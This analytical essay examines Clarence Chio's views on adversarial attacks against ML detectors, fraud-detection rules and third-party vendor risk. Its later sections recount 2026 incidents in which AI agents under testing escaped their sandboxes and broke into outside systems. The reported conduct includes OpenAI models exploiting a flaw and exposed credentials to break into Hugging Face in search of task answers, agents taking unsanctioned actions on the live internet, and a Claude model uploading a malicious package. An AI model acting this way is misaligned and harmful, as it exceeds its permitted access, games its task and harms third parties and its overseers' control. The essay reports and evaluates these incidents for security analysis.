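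Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident that involved adversarial examples or gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep learning model detects phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 the model's results were inconclusive for some 9,000 pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The team looked closely at a small part of the rest and found only tricks that had been known for decades.

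But the phishing data can't rule out cleverer attacks. The sample contained only pages that left the model uncertain, and gradient attacks often make a model confidently wrong. A page that completely fooled the detector would not have been included. The incident database has a similar gap, since it can include only attacks that someone noticed and reported.

Their second case was Facebook's spam detector, which has several layers that mix machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on sending many trial messages, and few events reach the deep learning at the bottom. The final decision draws on several layers and is delayed, so a spammer can't easily tell what caused it. This weakens the black-box attacks from Chio's talk, which depend on getting a clear answer to every query. It also suggests that a success rate against a single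 model overstates the danger to the whole system.

The third case was a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Researchers usually count queries to measure how much effort an attack takes, but a criminal who pays for skilled labour may prefer the faster method even if it takes twice as many.

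The researchers write in their slides that "given enough resources, any attack will be successful", which is close to Chio's claim about any motivated attacker. They conclude that defenders should make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile. This standard is more lenient than the one defensive distillation failed, because a defence that stops only attackers with limited knowledge still has value. They also reviewed 88 papers on adversarial machine learning from leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attacker's labour.

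The slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on whether real attackers compute gradients. Later papers on network intrusion detectors, which look for break-ins in network traffic, have not settled the question. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) and *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) both cite work by Apruzzese and other researchers for the absence of known cases, so they add little independent evidence. The 2026 paper also gives technical reasons why such attacks are difficult. Outsiders can't see a deployed detector's gradients and usually can't query it, and the measurements the detector uses depend on one another, so an attacker can't change them freely.

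Image recognition services are easier to query, but published attack success rates may still be misleading. Studies have reported fooling models more than 95% of the time with fewer than 1,000 queries. According to *Do Not Overestimate Black-Box Attacks*, several common mistakes inflate such figures, and the attacks work less well on real cloud services.

Vassilev and colleagues mention altered images that made self-driving cars swerve into oncoming lanes and classifiers mistake stop signs for speed limit signs. These results came from researchers, so they show that attacks can work outside a simulation, but not that criminals use them. Known cases of real evasion are cruder. For example, O'Reilly's *Security for Machine Learning*, a chapter from a different book, describes Islamic State operatives who blurred their logos to get past social media filters.

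Although the blurred logos involved no mathematics, they were still an evasion attack and just as much of a problem. An attacker can even run a sophisticated search without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) describes a gradient-based attack that picks promising changes to a file, tries them and keeps the best one. An attacker without gradients could follow the same steps but pick the changes at random. Apruzzese and colleagues' findings are therefore a good reason to test a system against simple tricks first, but they don't justify skipping tests against attackers altogether.

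## From fraud detection to the risks of outside vendors and AI agents

Fraud teams deal every day with the kind of attacker Apruzzese and colleagues describe, who guesses and keeps what works. Chio and Trisha Kothari founded Unit21 to sell software to these teams. Kothari had spent about four years at the online lender Affirm, first as an engineer and then as a product manager. In Asplund's interview *Trisha Kothari, CEO of Unit21, on the fraud problem in fintech*, Kothari recalls that fraud at Affirm changed constantly and was much higher at a shop selling hair extensions than at one selling mattresses. Older fraud software, written for bank accounts and cards, couldn't handle such differences, so Affirm spent a lot of time and money building its own.

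### Rules that investigators can change themselves

Unit21 sold a "no-code" system that let investigators write, test and change detection rules without asking engineers to program them. US banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so money launderers split large sums into smaller ones. Suppose a rule flags any customer who makes three cash deposits of $9,000 to $10,000 within a week, and launderers respond by depositing $8,000 at a time. The investigators draft a new rule that lowers the minimum to $7,000 and test it on last month's transactions, in which they have since confirmed 20 cases of laundering.

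| Rule | Alerts | Cases caught | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 to $10,000 | 40 | 10 of 20 | 25% | 50% |
| $7,000 to $10,000 | 200 | 16 of 20 | 8% | 80% |

The team can now decide whether finding six more cases is worth reviewing 160 more alerts, and it can switch to the new rule the same day. Kothari says the fraud team at Affirm was accountable for false alarms as well as fraud, because a lender can always end fraud by rejecting every transaction.

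Unit21 did best with companies that move money and either bear the losses from fraud or have a legal duty to look for financial crime. These companies need to be able to explain their decisions. A US bank that suspects money laundering has to file a report with the government describing what looked suspicious. The bank needs a description like "three deposits just under the limit in one week" rather than a model's score of nine out of ten. Kothari says in Schaulis's *Unit21's Mission-Based Approach* (2022), a sponsored profile, that a company that gets compliance wrong may have to shut down.

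Machine learning played a fairly modest part in this, considering that Unit21's co-founder Chio had co-written a book on it. In Asplund's interview, from about mid-2023 and some months before Chio started Coverbase, Kothari explains that Unit21 built a custom score for each customer from how that customer had resolved past cases. The score came with reasons, so investigators could see why one alert ranked above another. Kothari contrasts this with "black box" scores, and adds that eight out of ten may not mean the same at a stock-trading app as at a large bank. Chio and Freeman's book had also argued for decisions that people can explain. However, a score learned from a team's past decisions will probably rank a scheme low if the team has never recognised it.

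Unit21 also ran a consortium whose members pooled data on suspected fraudsters. Kothari reasoned that fraudsters exchange methods in chat groups, while companies are too worried about competition to do the same. A shared list makes it harder for a fraudster to move on to the next company, but a mistaken entry can just as easily do the same to an innocent customer.

In *Unit21, Risk and Compliance Infrastructure Preventing Financial Crime*, a funding announcement in FF News, Unit21 reports that it helped clients monitor 4.8 billion transactions worth $693 billion in 2022, and that this thwarted fraud attempts worth more than $764 million. That is about 0.1% of the value monitored. Unit21 doesn't explain how it counted a thwarted attempt. It also describes the consortium as covering more than 10% of adult consumer transactions in the US, whereas Kothari told Asplund that it held data on more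 than 10% of the adult population.

### From lying customers to outdated vendors

Chio learned from fraud work not to rely on an interested party's word. In the 2026 podcast from Third Party Threat Hunters, he points out that nobody hands over cash just because the person withdrawing it says the withdrawal is legitimate. Yet companies check their vendors by sending them a questionnaire, which can run to 400 questions, and having them describe their own security.

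The comparison is fair for self-reported answers, but a bank is in a much better position than a vendor's customer because it holds the account and can see and stop the withdrawal. A company sees little of what happens inside its vendor and, as Chio says later in the same podcast, relies on the vendor to share information. Unlike fraudsters, though, most vendors want to avoid a security breach, and a false answer may violate their contract. Honest answers that have gone out of date are probably a more common problem than false ones.

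Chio wrote about that problem in an Information Security Buzz article published on 18 March 2026. He uses the term "delegated trust" for the assumption that an outside service protects data as well as the organisation itself would. He believes that delegated trust is becoming "the largest attack surface in modern security". An attack surface is all the places where an attacker could try to get in.

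His argument starts from the broad access that outside software now has. Employees can sign up for an online service in minutes and connect it to company data before the security team knows about it. Developers build programs with other people's code, some of which runs with extensive privileges. For example, an analytics script on a website may record what visitors click and type, so an attacker who takes over the analytics company can collect the same information from all its customers' websites.

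This software also keeps changing after the customer has approved it, as vendors release features weekly, bring in new subcontractors and adjust permissions. Customers usually check vendors through questionnaires, annual reviews and SOC 2 reports, in which an outside auditor assesses a company's security controls. Each covers a single moment or past period. With weekly releases and a yearly review, the customer's evidence is on average six months and 26 releases old.

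Chio says AI services increase the risks of using outside vendors because they take in sensitive data, call other services and pass data along chains of subcontractors. Those chains shift as models and integrations change, so a customer may not know where its data has gone.

Most of this is hard to dispute, and it would hold even if breaches through vendors were rare. But "largest" requires a comparison with the other ways attackers get in, and Chio doesn't give one. Third parties were involved in 30% of breaches, according to Verizon's 2025 breach report, as cited by the trade publication GRC Report. That is a large share, but it contradicts Chio's remark in the podcast that most breaches have a third party somewhere in the chain. His article is a prediction about the next decade, so a single year's figure can't refute it.

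### Continuous evidence and the power to act on it

Chio thinks AI has made vendor questionnaires nearly meaningless. In Compliance Podcast Network's *Clarence Chio on Rethinking Third-Party Due Diligence in the Age of AI*, he argues that a vendor can use AI to write convincing answers, which the customer then uses AI to read. Automating this exchange would only speed up the same work, a result Day (2026) calls "faster horses" in *The Pace of TPRM*.

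Chio wants vendors to share evidence continuously and in a form that programs can read. One example is a software bill of materials, which lists the components in a program. When researchers find a flaw in a common component, a customer can search these lists for it immediately instead of writing to every vendor and waiting for replies. Coverbase has published an open-source tool, Trust MCP, which gives AI agents limited access to verified evidence about a vendor. According to Compliance Podcast Network, Chio thinks good systems should flag uncertainty and pass unclear cases to people instead of letting agents decide everything.

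A machine-readable record is easier to check than a questionnaire, but it isn't necessarily more accurate. A vendor can leave a component off the list, so the record's reliability depends heavily on who verifies it. A list of components also won't reveal a flaw that nobody has found yet.

Chio's other remedy is to treat procurement, the department that buys from vendors, as part of security. Procurement staff influence which tools a company buys and the terms for sharing data, reporting breaches and ending the contract, but their employers usually judge them on speed and savings. Chio objects that saving $10,000 on a contract matters little if the relationship exposes the company to a $10 million incident. The comparison leaves out how likely the incident is. On those figures, the cheaper contract is a bad deal if it raises the chance of the incident by more than 0.1 percentage points, but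 a company would struggle to measure so small a difference between two vendors.

Coverbase sells the monitoring that Chio recommends. According to his biography under the March article, the company recently raised $20 million to automate 90% of vendor management, so he has a strong financial interest in persuading readers that annual reviews are failing. But he concedes that "detection without leverage becomes frustrating." A company that learns of a worrying change at its payment processor usually can't switch the processor off or replace it overnight, so Chio calls delegated trust an incentive problem more than a tooling problem. An alert is much more useful to a customer that has negotiated a way out of the contract, or that can restrict the vendor's access while it investigates.

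### Intrusions through outside software

In August 2025, attackers stole access tokens belonging to Drift, an AI chat tool that many companies had connected to their customer records at Salesforce. According to an episode description on Play Podcasts, they used the tokens to export data from hundreds of companies, and Google's researchers estimated that over 700 were potentially affected. Because these companies had already given Drift access, the attackers didn't need to break into Salesforce's own platform.

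The other case involved Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and knows a great deal about AI and security. As eSecurity Planet reported in *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems...* (2026), researchers at the startup Cathedral said in October that their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software. The agents took under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customer contact and account details, but said Cathedral had overstated the risk and broken the rules of Anthropic's bug-bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws. Cathedral said it had followed research standards.

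Both cases support Chio's view that a company's defences are only as good as those of the software it connects to. They are weaker evidence for his remedy, continuous monitoring, because neither shows that it would have raised an alarm in time. The Anthropic intrusion did not expose model weights, source code or users' conversations, which suggests that it also matters how much an intruder can reach from a vendor's software. Chio does write that companies should constrain their relationships with vendors as well as monitor them, but he says much more about monitoring.

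### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, announced that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its systems. The company said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it did not know which model was behind the attack. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) said that the agents were its own. It had been testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks, with reduced safeguards and in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. The models escaped this environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers. On 26 August, OpenAI reported in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that most of the agents already had the correct answer to their task and that its grader would have accepted it.

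Chio discussed the incident on the Third Party Threat Hunters podcast. The episode is undated, but the host says they are recording a few days after the incident and both speakers name OpenAI, so they must have recorded it after 21 July and very probably before the August account. Chio did not doubt that the break-in had happened. He compared ExploitGym to a contest that the US defence research agency DARPA held at DEF CON in 2016, in which programs attacked one another without human help, and said that far more money had since gone into training. But he accused OpenAI of "a bit of fear-mongering", called the story great marketing, and described the failure as "kind of elementary". He said someone had left a working credential where the model could find it, and the model used it.

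The companies' own accounts include such credentials, but also a good deal more:

| Stage | What the models used |
|---|---|
| Leaving OpenAI's test environment | A previously unknown flaw in outside software |
| Getting into Hugging Face accounts | 14 credentials that were exposed on the public internet |
| Running commands on Hugging Face's servers | Previously unknown flaws in how the company processed data |
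| Spreading to other systems | More credentials, taken from those servers |

Chio picked out one real step and treated it as the whole attack. Speaking too early does not fully explain this, because OpenAI's statement of 21 July had already mentioned both stolen credentials and unknown flaws. Willison (2026), an independent developer who read Hugging Face's technical timeline, called the attack "very sophisticated". It was also wasteful, since most of the agents' roughly 17,600 actions failed, as Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. Agents that can make thousands of attempts over a weekend will find an exposed key if there is one, and some may also find an obscure flaw.

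The incident fits Chio's March article better than his comments on the podcast. The test environment had no direct internet access, but OpenAI let the models install software packages through Artifactory, a JFrog program that did have access. The models exploited a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet. OpenAI had given an outside product the internet access it withheld from the models, so the test's isolation depended on that product.

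### Are the common ways in still the obvious ones?

Chio concluded from the leftover credential that the most common ways into a system are the most obvious, although people talk about new models finding ingenious paths through obscure code. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has since tested models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network designed to have no obvious way in. AISI built the network, put its design through a security review and planted no weaknesses in it.

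According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, the two OpenAI models compromised the network in every run they completed, and both did original security research to do so. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the Hugging Face incident, failed in every attempt. In April, the best result was still a first win against a small, weakly defended network. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

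The conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real company's defenders might have noticed something in five hours.

Zero Energy can't show whether Chio is right about what is common, because AISI deliberately left out the common weaknesses. An attacker who finds a key will still use it, and looking for exposed credentials is still an easy and sensible first step for a defender. But a company that has found and removed all of them can no longer assume that only a rare human expert could get in. Chio's remark was a reasonable guide to most past break-ins, but it is becoming less reliable as models improve.

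### Was it marketing?

OpenAI had something to gain from the story. Its July statement encouraged defenders to apply for access to its models, and Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported its argument that such models could help security teams find weaknesses before attackers do. When the technical report came out in August, one of the hosts of Security Conversations' *A Thousand Agents Walk Into Hugging Face* (2026) thought OpenAI had written it for policymakers rather than for the people who would have to stop such an attack.

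On the other hand, OpenAI didn't choose the timing, because Hugging Face had already gone public and reported the break-in to law enforcement. Some of what OpenAI later admitted is also poor advertising. One of its teams had noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp how serious this was. OpenAI then restarted its hacking tests.

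Other developers soon reported similar incidents. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during security tests. Meta confirmed a case of its own, according to CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026), and so did Google, according to The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026). These companies also sell or promote AI models, so their reports don't rule out a shared interest in making the technology look powerful.

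AISI, which has no model to sell, had much the same experience. According to its *Incident Report* of 4 August, AISI ran one hacking challenge 122 times across several models, and in 10 of those runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Chio may be right that OpenAI used its story to its advantage, but the behaviour was real and not unique to OpenAI.

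The other incidents also give some support to his view that the failures were elementary, although the mistakes were often the testers'. Anthropic had told its models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. OpenAI describes the same kind of error at Irregular, an outside company that tests its models. AISI had deliberately given its agents open internet access.

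Some of these agents targeted the kind of trust that Chio wrote about in March. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, where other people's programs could have installed it. AISI has since found that, without being told to, GPT-6 Astra attempts such supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.
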